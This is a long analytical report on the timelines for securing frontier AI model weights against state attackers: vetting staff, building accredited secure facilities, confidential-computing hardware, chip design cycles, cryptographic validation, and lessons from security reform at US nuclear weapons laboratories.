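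Thiergart and colleagues don't say how long the scheme would take to set up. The individual checks should take weeks, since they have no government queue. A lab would probably need much longer to write the criteria, get legal advice in each place where it has staff, train interviewers, and persuade existing employees to accept the new terms. It can do most of that work before any model crosses a threshold.

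### Finding the security staff

A lab must also hire people to run all this, and there is little evidence on how long that takes. ClearanceJobs describes the defence industry as "already competing aggressively for cleared talent", and AI labs that want people with experience of foreign intelligence services must recruit from much the same pool. A lab with a classified contract could save time by hiring people who already hold clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reports that, within the defence department, approving a transfer to a new organisation takes about two days.

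The labs have said little that helps with scheduling. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the industry, and Nevo made a similar proposal for key staff. Both wanted the clearances so that companies could receive classified warnings about threats. This would involve far fewer people than vetting everyone near the weights, and the eight-month figure is a fair guide to how long it would take. Press reports in July 2025 described new limits at OpenAI on which employees could see work on unreleased models. Such limits are a quick way to reduce insider risk, because fewer people then need the slower vetting.

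The two-person rules increase the number of staff a lab needs. Keeping two custodians in a shielded area around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Suppose recruiting them takes four months, their notice periods last three, and private vetting takes two. Done one after another, these steps take nine months. If the lab starts vetting as soon as candidates accept, the vetting fits inside the notice period and the total drops to seven months. If the custodians need government clearances instead, which currently take eight months, the total is a year even when the clearance process starts at acceptance.

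## Building and accrediting secure facilities

The custodians of the weights also need a secure place to work. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues models this workplace on the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that the US government has approved for its most closely held intelligence. A SCIF takes one to two years or more from planning to approval, according to industry estimates. Agencies don't appear to publish figures that could confirm this, as they do for clearances. The estimates also may not apply to an AI data centre, which needs far more power and cooling than an ordinary SCIF.

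### The stages of a SCIF

US agencies build SCIFs under a directive called ICD 705. The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). An accrediting official, acting for the government, approves the plans before construction and certifies the finished space. The stages below follow *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by staff of the engineering firm AECOM.

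| Stage | What happens | What must exist before the project moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A government agency takes on the project | An accrediting official |
| Concept | Planners assess the risks and fill in checklists on construction and leaked signals | The official's approval of the concept |
| Design | Architects fix the walls, the doors and the routes of pipes and cables | The official's approval of the final design |
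| Construction security plan | The site security manager sets out how to control workers, drawings and deliveries | The official's approval, before anyone awards the building contract |
| Construction | Builders work to the approved drawings while the manager inspects | A finished shell |
| Interim accreditation | The team tests the space, installs computers and furniture, and completes a final checklist | The official's interim approval |
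| Final accreditation | The official verifies the result | Final approval, with periodic inspections afterwards |

These steps can overlap only slightly, because under the rules companies are to consult the official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. Some defence contractors build before they have a sponsor, to get a head start on a contract they expect to win. Adamo Security, a firm that builds SCIFs, warns in *A look at the build-on-risk model* that such a building may never get accreditation, which would waste most of the money. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, tells its teams that accreditation starts in the planning phase and must be complete by the time the builder hands over the facility.

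The suggested standard wall is fairly ordinary, with three layers of wallboard on metal or wooden studs, sound-absorbing fill between the studs, and sealant at the top and bottom. The delays the industry reports have more to do with approvals and supplies. Adamo Security says the main hurdle at the accreditation stage is coordinating with outside government representatives. Buying a prefabricated room doesn't avoid accreditation, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that manufacturers may be wrong to claim their products can be accredited without changes.

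The rules also limit who can do the work. US companies should use US citizens to design and build SCIFs, though they may use permanent residents, and the official must approve extra precautions for anyone else. A contractor could manage this for a single floor of offices, but it would be harder on a large AI site with thousands of construction workers.

### Estimates of the total time

Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article by a property company, estimates that planning, construction and accreditation usually take 12 to 24 months or longer. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), from a trade magazine, gives 12 to 18 months and predicts that new rules expected in 2025 could double this to 24 to 36 months. The rules had not arrived by mid-2026, so the longer estimate is untested.

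Neither article gives the number of projects behind its estimate or the time each stage takes. Both urge companies to start early, and a property company stands to earn fees from those that do. The government probably doesn't have good data on how long each SCIF took either, since it seems to have trouble counting them. GAO recommended that the agencies that accredit SCIFs report their inventories on time, and lists the recommendation as only partly addressed.

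In January 2025, Brown and colleagues report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to review all their SCIFs by the end of that year and finish any upgrades by the end of 2028. This gave them almost four years for the whole stock, which gives some idea of how long upgrades take. In May 2026, the government withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans. Cushman & Wakefield expects individual programmes to set their own dates until a revised standard appears, and notes that existing SCIFs will not be exempt from it. An AI lab that designs a building to the 2021 rules therefore risks having to alter it.

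### What the SL5 Standard asks of a building

Thiergart and colleagues call the shielded areas Red Zones. A lab would need one even for terminals in a city office far from the data centre. The main building rules are:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and these must not open and must block radio signals and light.
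- Besides the radio shielding, separate power equipment stops an eavesdropper from learning anything by monitoring the power line. Wireless devices are banned.
- Each entrance has two interlocking doors, with sensors to detect anyone who follows an authorised person through.
- Machines that process the weights sit in shielded racks, which add a second barrier inside the first.
- Cables that carry traffic from the weight enclaves out of a Red Zone run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

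Sites can join the isolated network only through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Weight enclaves in different buildings have no direct connection to each other. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all software has to pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs there. Experiments written by AI models run on the wider isolated network.

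The cap on outgoing data strongly affects the design. Text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a cap of one megabyte per second would still let out about 250,000 tokens per second. Labs could make better use of that allowance by summarising results inside the enclave or removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. Training one model in two buildings is much harder, because the sites must repeatedly exchange updates, which are about as large as the model unless compressed. For two terabytes of weights, a single exchange under this cap would take the same 23 days as stealing them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that for some kinds of training, sites could exchange updates once a day on encrypted physical media. A lab that can't work this way has to fit all the chips for a training run into one building.

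The draft also removes the government from the approval process by having the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. This avoids finding a sponsor and waiting for officials, which may be the least predictable parts of a SCIF project. However, the manager who oversaw construction could then certify the result, whereas ICD 705 gives those jobs to different people. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question.

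A lab might need only some of these rules. According to the draft, the right subset of ICD 705 depends on whether the lab wants to prevent only the theft of weights or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, protects ideas that people discuss aloud but does little to protect a file of several terabytes. A lab concerned only with weights might therefore finish sooner.

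### How fast AI data centres go up

Commercial AI data centres can go up faster than many SCIFs. xAI says it built the first stage of its Colossus site in Memphis, with 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory, so the 122 days do not include constructing the building. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began work in June 2024 on a site that OpenAI uses. About 15 months later, in September 2025, it announced that the first two buildings were live.

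A secure site would probably take longer to open than an ordinary one, because much of the security design has to be done before construction. If that design took six months (a guess) and construction then took 15, the site would open after 21 months. Any such delay hurts a lab in a race, so the lab may prefer to put up an ordinary building and secure it later.

SCIF estimates are a weak guide to projects on this scale. Area Development describes SCIFs ranging from a shipping container to a whole building, at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At the higher price, 200,000 square feet would cost $200 million, which a developer spending billions on chips could afford. Power and heat are harder problems. The first two buildings at Abilene were designed for more than 200 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. In a shielded version, large power lines and cooling pipes would have to pass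 through the shield without carrying signals out. Other large high-security buildings, such as the uranium storage building at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, don't have to power and cool tens of thousands of chips.

The estimate of 12 to 24 months could therefore be too long or too short for an AI lab. Self-accreditation would save time, but shielding at this scale would add work that has no public record. For a full training site, the added work probably outweighs the time saved. A small site could plausibly match the SCIF estimate.

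### Retrofitting an existing data centre

Some protections are easy to add to a working data centre, such as alarms, encryption devices and extra checks at the doors. Radio shielding is much harder to add because it sits inside the structure. In one wall design suggested by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, signal-blocking metal foil goes between plywood and wallboard, so adding it later means taking the wall apart. Under the rules, the government's specialist in leaked signals is to review the plans and, where practicable, build the countermeasures into the design. Area Development expected that some SCIF upgrades would require demolishing the interior down to the bare shell.

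Every opening in the shield is a possible leak. A metal pipe or cable that passes through a wall can carry signals out. Brown and colleagues list the usual remedies, including filters on power lines, non-conductive breaks, and separation between wiring for protected and unprotected information. Fitting these in an existing AI data centre could mean rerouting much of its power and cooling.

A retrofit also disrupts work. Defence contractors can sometimes rent accredited space while upgrading their own, although Area Development notes that few providers offer it and some agencies don't allow it. An AI lab is unlikely to find a spare secure site with enough chips for its training runs, so it would have to stop work or upgrade its building in stages.

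However, the SCIF rules let a company keep an existing brick or concrete wall if it meets the standard, and Nevo called for a study of whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted. A lab could also install shielded racks without rebuilding the walls. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much signal the racks must block, or whether enclaves need separation by rack, room or building. If separating enclaves by rack were enough and the rules for the outer shield could be relaxed, a retrofit might take far less time.

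Comer and Young (2026) proposed a more radical redesign in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation on protecting an AI data centre from states. They listed the steps the site had to perform and removed every feature it could do without. The resulting special-purpose site would have fixed software, no networking, tightly restricted deliveries and very few people present, and it would run intermittently and tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited upside.

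Their slides describe a design exercise, and nobody has shown that a lab could work productively in such a place. If they are right, though, some of the most important security decisions come before architectural design begins, and retrofitting is a poor option for top-tier protection. The SL5 draft makes a different compromise, putting the weights in a strict enclave within a more flexible research network.

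### A small site for running models

The pilot sites that Nevo proposed avoid some of these problems, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Ten chips could hold one copy, and 300 could hold 30. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 300-chip site would draw 600 kilowatts, a small fraction of the power at Abilene. Its output, mostly text, would also fit under the cap on outgoing data.

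Staff could also train and test individual protections at the pilot sites before full-scale construction, and government clients could do sensitive work there. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them through public-private partnerships, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

A pilot's small size would limit its usefulness for protecting a newly dangerous model. A few hundred chips would support only a little of the automated AI research that the SL5 draft mainly addresses, so a lab might have to choose between fully protecting its model and making full use of it.

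Building a pilot before a full-scale site also lengthens the schedule. If the pilot took 18 months and the full-scale site another 24, the two would take three and a half years, longer than the two to three years of Nevo's sprint. Starting the full-scale site before the pilot was finished would save time, but builders could apply fewer lessons from the pilot.

### Standards still in draft

Labs that want to build now have no settled standard to follow. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well for the environments they were written for but were not designed for AI training. They tend to focus inspection on traffic that crosses a data centre's boundary, whereas training moves enormous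 amounts of data between chips inside it. They also give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a model that labs save during training, and rarely recommend enough protection against leaked signals for unclassified sites. The study recommends adapting an existing government catalogue of controls, as Thiergart and colleagues have done.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes that catalogue, released SP 800-239, a draft on AI data centres, in the summer of 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft covers the computing environment, including access, management and data storage, and was open for comment until 25 September 2026. It is voluntary for private companies, though earlier NIST publications have become requirements in government contracts. It leaves out the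 site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff, which NIST plans to cover in a related project.

Other work may fill the gap. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by a member of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres, as well as talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A lab that starts building before this work is finished has to guess what it will require. Since shielding and wall openings are the hardest features to change later, it makes sense to build those to the strictest likely standard and leave alarms, locks and procedures until the rules are clearer.

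## Chip development cycles and hardware security

A shielded building keeps outsiders away from the machines, but an intruder who takes over a server's software can still copy the weights from its memory unless the hardware prevents it. AI chips from NVIDIA, the largest supplier, have a feature meant to prevent this, called confidential computing. In the first two chip generations with the feature, customers could use it on a single chip about one and a half to two years after NVIDIA announced the chip. Protections that need a new chip design take longer, and a buyer has to ask for them well before the design is final.

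### How confidential computing works

An AI chip sits in a server run by a general-purpose processor, called the host, which loads a model's weights onto the chip. Anyone who controls the host's software can normally copy the weights. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted except inside a few protected areas. It mainly serves customers who rent computers in the cloud and don't fully trust the operator, but a lab could also use it to protect weights from hackers or dishonest administrators in its own data centre.

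NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how its H100 chip does this from experiments, patents and the public parts of its software. The main steps are:

1. **Root of trust:** During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into each chip's fuses. The key is unique and permanent, and NVIDIA issues a certificate that vouches for it.
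2. **Secure boot:** When the chip starts, a fixed program checks that NVIDIA has signed the next piece of firmware before running it. Each piece then checks the one after it.
3. **Session keys:** The chip and a protected virtual machine on the host agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
4. **Memory isolation:** The chip fences off most of its memory and blocks the rest of the server from reading it. It also hides its control settings. When Gu and colleagues scanned about four million addresses, the share that returned data fell from 8% to 0.02% with the feature on.
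5. **Attestation:** The chip signs a report containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with approved values from NVIDIA.
6. **Decryption on the device:** The virtual machine encrypts data and puts it in a staging area that the whole server can see. The chip copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it there. Results return the same way.

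Attestation lets a lab control where its weights can run. The lab can store them encrypted and release the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. A thief who copied the file, or who controlled the rest of the server, would get only encrypted data.

To do this, the H100 needs an Intel or AMD host processor with its own trusted environment, and compatible virtualisation software (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). The weights pass through the host's protected virtual machine on their way to the chip, so an attacker who breaks into that machine can take them. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers describing flaws in Intel's and AMD's trusted environments.

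In their own experiments, they found smaller gaps in the H100. The chip encrypts the content of commands from the host but leaves some surrounding information readable, and an attacker could reorder, repeat or drop commands. The leaks they confirmed exposed control data, not weights. They could not assess NVIDIA's main programming layer, which carries the weights, because its code is closed.

### From announcement to working feature

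NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, with confidential computing as one of its features. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the chip reached the market in late 2022, but NVIDIA did not release software support for the feature until July 2023, and then only as a private preview. Judging by an analyst note from NAND Research (2024), a general release that supported one chip at a time followed around the end of April 2024. Early buyers therefore owned the hardware for roughly a year and a half before they could rely on the feature.

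A large model needs several chips working together, and support for confidential computing across chips took longer. NVIDIA released a mode for servers with eight H100s that encrypts traffic between the host and the chips. To preserve speed, it does not encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered confidential H100s in production.

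Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that it also encrypts the memory attached to the chip, but the paper includes no tests of confidential Blackwells because no cloud provider offered them at the time. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed the feature for a single Blackwell B200 in its release notes. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026) had run eight B200s with encrypted links for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

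| Generation | Announced | One chip in confidential mode | Several chips with encrypted links |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | About April 2024 (25 months) | Left out of the eight-chip mode |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | By August 2025 (17 months) | By June 2026 (27 months) |
| Vera Rubin | January 2026 | Included, according to NVIDIA | Claimed for a rack of 72 chips |

Blackwell is still missing one promised feature, Trusted I/O, which would let the chip read the host's protected memory without the staging area. Gu and colleagues report that the first code supporting it entered Linux, the operating system most AI servers use, in February 2026, with more to follow. Asad and Grunseid were still waiting for it on their system in June.

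NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that Vera Rubin will protect a whole rack at close to normal speed. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that the first systems had begun shipping. Since software trailed hardware in the two earlier generations, a lab shouldn't count on the new protection until it has run its own models with that protection turned on.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on the same machine with the feature on and off. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if customers adopt the technology, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

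Hardware security slowed a large model by about 1.5% on four B200s and about 3% on eight. The slowdown depended heavily on the software and the job. The standard version of a popular program for serving models lost 34% to 39% of its speed on a single chip, while a patched version lost under 1% on a different model. On eight chips, the slowdown was 14% for replies of about 250 tokens and about 1% for replies of 2,000. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal speed, which fits the best of these results.

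The slowdown was larger for training. With eight chips, each step took 11% to 13% longer in two of the three setups tested and 24% longer in the third, which used a lower-precision number format. Encryption barely slows the calculations, but it slows the movement of data, and chips exchange data constantly during training. A 13% slowdown would extend a 90-day training run to about 102 days. That delay would matter to a lab in a race, but it may be worth accepting to protect a model that a state wants to steal.

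These tests used one server, which may be too small for a frontier model. Its eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model wouldn't fit. Training runs use thousands of servers, and chips in different servers normally send data straight across the network. Confidential mode blocks this route, so the data must go through the host processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of rerouting the data. On this evidence, a lab could run a mid-sized model in confidential mode today but couldn't assume that the mode would work for a frontier training run.

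The mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a job is slow, because those tools could leak protected data. NVIDIA advertises that customers don't need to change their code, but according to its operations guide, some programming features don't work in this mode.

### What commercial chips leave out

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes stronger protections than NVIDIA sells. Model weights should stay encrypted until they reach the AI chip, and only the chip should be able to decrypt them. The chip should also control who can read its memory, so that someone with full control of the host can't override it. They note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend instead on the host's trusted environment. As an alternative, they point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the host processor.

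Attestation can confirm that a machine is running approved software, but an attacker might still get the weights out by combining permitted operations. For example, one harmless operation might copy part of a large array, while another sends results to the user. Running them in the wrong order could send out the weights piece by piece. Ascend-CC addresses this by having firmware check the order of operations. A lab could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak the weights. This would make its software more complicated, but the lab wouldn't need the chip maker's help.

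Commercial threat models also exclude at least the sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues say this is because opening a modern chip package and probing its connections is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That is less reassuring against an OC5 attacker, who could use a budget of up to $1 billion to buy many chips of the same model and ruin them for practice before touching the target.

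In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the trusted execution environments of current Intel and AMD processors with fairly cheap equipment. The manufacturers do not promise protection against such attacks, but confidential AI chips depend on those processors and so share the weakness. Firmware updates may not fix it, in which case labs would have to wait for redesigned processors.

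### Tamper-resistant hardware

Other industries already build hardware to resist physical attack. Banks keep secret keys in boxes with sensors that erase the keys if someone drills into the casing, and payment card terminals have similar protection. The US military has an anti-tamper policy for weapons and equipment that an enemy might capture.

AI chips are harder to protect this way because they produce so much heat. In one training test by Asad and Grunseid, the chips drew 960 watts each, and a cooling system has to remove that heat continuously through the same casing that would need to be sealed. A bank's box does far less computing and can stay closed for years.

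If an alarm erases the weights on a chip, the lab can reload them from another copy. Even at 3.5 gigabytes per second, the slowest bulk loading speed Asad and Grunseid reported, refilling a B200's memory would take under a minute. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a large cluster. If each chip raised one every ten years, a site with 20,000 chips would have five or six a day, and each could interrupt a training run.

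Researchers have proposed placing an AI chip and a small security processor inside one casing that detects tampering. Thiergart and colleagues ask for protection wherever weights are unencrypted, including in the computing cores, but let each lab choose the method. They also want chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since a backdoor added at the factory could bypass the other protections.

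Some of the necessary knowledge may already exist in anti-tamper technology that the US government has not shared. Nevo proposes licensing or releasing some of it, using small-business research grants to make it cheaper to build into hardware, and setting up sites where specialists would try to break AI hardware. These steps could shorten the research, but chip makers would still have to fit the results into their design schedules.

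### The chip design cycle

A chip's design is final at tapeout, when the designer sends it to the factory. Designing a leading chip and bringing it to volume supply commonly takes about three years or more. The table gives an illustrative schedule, but real projects vary and makers rarely publish the details.

| Stage | What happens | Months | Can a buyer still add a security feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
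| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip will contain | 12 | Yes |
| Detailed design | Engineers lay out the circuits and simulate them | 12 | Only small changes |
| Tapeout to samples | The factory makes the first chips | 4 | No |
| Testing | Engineers look for faults and may order a corrected version | 6 | Only in firmware |
| Volume production | The factory increases output | 6 | Only in firmware |

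The total is 40 months. If a lab persuaded a chip maker to add a feature in October 2026, just as work on a new architecture began, it would have chips in volume in February 2030, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. If software then trailed by a year and a half, as it did for the H100, the lab would have a working feature in the second half of 2031.

On the same schedule, chip makers fix the architecture 28 months before volume supply. For a chip that becomes widely available at the end of 2028, that would be around August 2026. Reaching SL5 by 2028 will therefore probably depend on features that chip makers have already chosen and whatever they can add in firmware.

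NVIDIA now releases a new chip generation every year, with several designs in progress at once. A lab that fails to get a security feature into one generation may therefore lose a year rather than a whole development cycle, but only if the chipmaker agrees to include the feature in the next one. A single lab may struggle to get that agreement, because most customers don't face OC5 attackers and won't want to pay for the protection. Google designs its own AI chips, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was designing one with Broadcom, so those two developers can set some of their own requirements, though they still have to wait for the chips to be manufactured.

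Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to write the security features into purchase contracts and to test a sample of chips before accepting delivery. The tests should check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation gives valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. If the chips fail, the lab could have to use the previous generation or wait for the next cycle, so seeing samples while the maker is still testing them would help.

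### Chip security legislation

The most prominent US proposal on AI chip security concerns smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification within 180 days of enactment. It would also have the Commerce and Defense departments study further security mechanisms.

No maker could design new silicon in 180 days, so the first requirement would have to work through firmware, software or features already in the chips. That requirement would help the government find diverted chips but would do little to prevent weight theft from a chip in a US data centre. The study is more relevant to labs. If it led to a requirement for tamper protection, every maker would have to include it, so no lab would have to bargain for it alone. Even then, the requirement would reach products only after another design cycle.

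### The queue for cryptographic validation

The SL5 draft also requires devices that encrypt traffic between buildings to be validated at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. The standard has four levels, and Level 3 adds stronger protection against physical tampering.

To get a certificate, a vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the product. The laboratory sends its results to a validation programme run by NIST and Canada's cyber security agency, whose reviewers may ask questions. The certificate covers a particular version, so a later change to the product can require a new review. In 2024 and 2025, vendors commonly reported waiting more than a year after submission. The length of the queue changes, and buyers can check NIST's public list of products under review.

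If laboratory testing took six months and the queue eighteen, a new encryptor would be certified two years after its design was finished. An AI lab can avoid that wait by buying a product that is already certified, but its choice is limited because the draft requires devices from two different suppliers at each connection. Older certificates may not help, because the draft specifies FIPS 140-3, and NIST's transition plan set September 2026 as the end date for certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2.

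Government agencies and their contractors can also use encryptors that the NSA certifies as "Type 1", a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues say these may be preferable if the government cooperates, and they haven't settled whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against the most capable states. A lab would need a government partner to get Type 1 devices, so it should decide which standard it needs before ordering equipment for its sites.

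## Security reform at US nuclear weapons laboratories, 1998 to 2012

In the 1990s the US government came to suspect that China had obtained American warhead designs, and its nuclear weapons laboratories then had to change their management, vetting, computers and guards together. The laboratories are a close precedent for an AI lab because they also employ scientists who produce information that rival states want. The precedent is discouraging because the changes met delays. A president's order took more than a year to reach the laboratories. The government raised its defence standard after the attacks of September 2001, and several sites did not expect to meet it on time.

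The Department of Energy owns the weapons sites and pays contractors to run them. The Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories design weapons. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee works with enriched uranium, and the Pantex plant in Texas assembles warheads.

### A presidential order and its first year

In 1995, a US intelligence agency obtained a Chinese document that described seven American warheads. In 1997, Department of Energy officials briefed the president's National Security Advisor on suspected espionage. President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 on 11 February 1998. He ordered a new counterintelligence office under an FBI executive with direct access to the Secretary of Energy, and told the department to write security goals into the laboratories' contracts, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's unclassified summary, *Presidential Decision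 Directive No. 61*. The office's director had 90 days from his arrival to report, and the secretary had 120 days to tell the White House what the department had done.

The dates of what followed come from President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), an inquiry led by the former senator Warren Rudman and usually called the Rudman report:

- **1 April 1998:** The FBI executive started work.
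- **1 July 1998:** He delivered his report on time, a day after the Secretary of Energy resigned.
- **18 August 1998:** Bill Richardson became secretary.
- **13 November 1998:** Richardson sent the White House a plan with 31 actions.
- **4 March 1999:** The department issued its implementation plan to the laboratories.

If the 120 days ran from the president's signing, Richardson's plan was due in June 1998 and came five months late. The laboratories received their instructions 386 days after the signing. The gap between secretaries explains about seven weeks of that time. Rudman's panel attributed much of the rest to resistance. Officials fought over which laboratories the programme would cover and who would have to take a lie detector test. Some declined to help, saying the programme wouldn't work, and White House budget staff opposed paying for it.

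By June 1999, the department had reported that it had substantially carried out the directive, but the panel found that the department still lacked a revised policy on foreign visitors and an effective polygraph programme.

### The Cox report, Wen Ho Lee and the new agency

The suspected espionage had become a public scandal by then. Investigators looking for the source of information on the W-88 warhead had settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos, who lost his job in March 1999. In May, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published its conclusion that China had stolen design information on US nuclear weapons.

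The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board strongly criticized the department's management but was cautious in its conclusions about the espionage. It found that key facts about the W-88 had been available to many government and military bodies since at least 1983, so the leak might not have come from a laboratory. The investigators had considered only the laboratories' bomb designers and only a four-year period. The board also found that the evidence did not fully support either the most dramatic claims of damage or the department's reassurances.

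Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. The Justice Department indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one (Congressional Research Service, 2007). He had spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, and the judge apologised to him. Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to take jobs at the laboratories. The damage to recruitment mattered because people without US citizenship earned 40% of the science and engineering doctorates awarded by American universities in 1995, as Rudman's panel noted. A clumsy search for a spy could drive applicants away from AI labs in the same way.

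Rudman's panel mainly proposed moving the weapons work into a partly or wholly independent agency. Congress chose partial independence and created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in an October 1999 law. The agency opened in March 2000, only nine months after the panel reported. It could open quickly because Congress was mostly putting existing offices under a new head. The panel had warned that reorganising offices would almost certainly not be enough without a change in attitudes.

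### Why the laboratories resisted

Rudman's panel traced the resistance partly to a real conflict between secrecy and science, which depends on sharing ideas. Nuclear researchers also knew far more about their work than the administrators who wrote the security rules, so they could easily regard the rules as uninformed. Many officials blamed the laboratories' culture for security failures, though the panel noted that these officials had no agreed definition of that culture.

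Managers had also learned that they could outlast a reform. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years. In December 1990, a task force set up by one secretary proposed security reforms, which all but disappeared after a new administration arrived two years later. A deputy secretary drew up another list of measures in 1996, and the department dropped it after he left.

Some small security tasks took years. From the department's own audits, the panel listed 45 months to repair a doorknob that stuck open and let people into sensitive areas, and 35 months to write a work order for a new lock. Writing and approving a laboratory's network security plan took 31 months. The panel chose these cases because they were remarkable, so they are not typical, but they show that a task with almost no technical lead time can take three years if nobody is accountable for it. When the panel asked senior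 officials whom they reported to, they always answered "It depends." Sandia alone had reported to nine different security organisations.

### Polygraphs

Clinton's directive led the department to consider polygraph tests for staff with access to its most sensitive programmes. The government may require such tests of contractors' employees in these programmes, a power AI companies lack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department began its first polygraph screening programme in March 1999 and tested about 800 people. The department published a rule that December in the Federal Register (1999).

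Scientists objected at public hearings that polygraph tests were unreliable and insulting. In a 2003 review, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to justify relying on them to screen employees. The review gave the example of a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that includes ten spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. If the examiners relaxed it until only about 40 loyal employees failed, they would catch only two spies.

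Supporters of the tests can answer that these figures leave out spies who are deterred, or who confess, because they fear failing. But a laboratory still has to decide what to do with 1,600 people who failed. Congress told the department to write new polygraph rules, and the department narrowed the programme in 2006, so the government was still deciding whom to test eight years after Clinton's directive. The episode suggests that an AI lab should check that a vetting method works before risking staff goodwill on it.

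### Removable disks and the shutdown of 2004

In the spring of 1999, Richardson ordered the weapons laboratories to shut down their classified computers for several weeks while they improved security. Rudman's panel found in June that an employee could still copy secret weapons information onto a tape, pocket it and leave. A year later, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared at Los Alamos and then turned up. Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) quotes Rudman's complaint that the department had done very little to follow his panel's advice.

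In July 2004, Los Alamos reported that two more classified disks were missing. After this and a laser accident that injured a student's eye, the director stopped almost all work at the laboratory. Staff returned in stages, and some of the riskiest work did not resume until early 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at about $121 million, while the NNSA's estimate was as high as $370 million. Investigators then concluded that the disks had never been made, although someone had issued inventory labels for them.

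The shutdown also hurt morale. Employees attacked the director on a public blog, and he left in 2005. Many staff retired around this time, though some probably did so because they feared for their pensions while the government was putting the contract to run the laboratory out to bid.

The 2004 shutdown did not end Los Alamos's security problems. In 2006, police found classified documents from the laboratory, some on a portable drive, in the home of a former contract worker. If the laboratory had known exactly how many disks it had, it could have determined within days whether any were missing in 2004. A similar measure for AI labs, useful and quick to adopt, is to keep count of every copy of their weights, including checkpoints.

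### The design basis threat

While the laboratories struggled to protect information, the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what the government expected of their physical defences. The department's guards trained against a "design basis threat", a classified description of the attackers that each site must be able to defeat. RAND's attacker classes serve roughly the same purpose for AI labs. Officials recognised immediately after the attacks that the existing design basis threat, from 1999, was obsolete.

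Within hours of the September 11 attacks, sites put more guards on duty and searched more vehicles. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) shows that these measures were hard to sustain. Each site spent an unplanned $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week, mostly on overtime. The guards became tired, trained less and were harder to retain, and slow security clearances delayed their replacements. One site had to put off buying weapons that could stop an armoured vehicle. Most sites never tested whether the extra measures would defeat a serious attack. Emergency measures at an AI lab could likewise take up the people and money it needs for slower security work.

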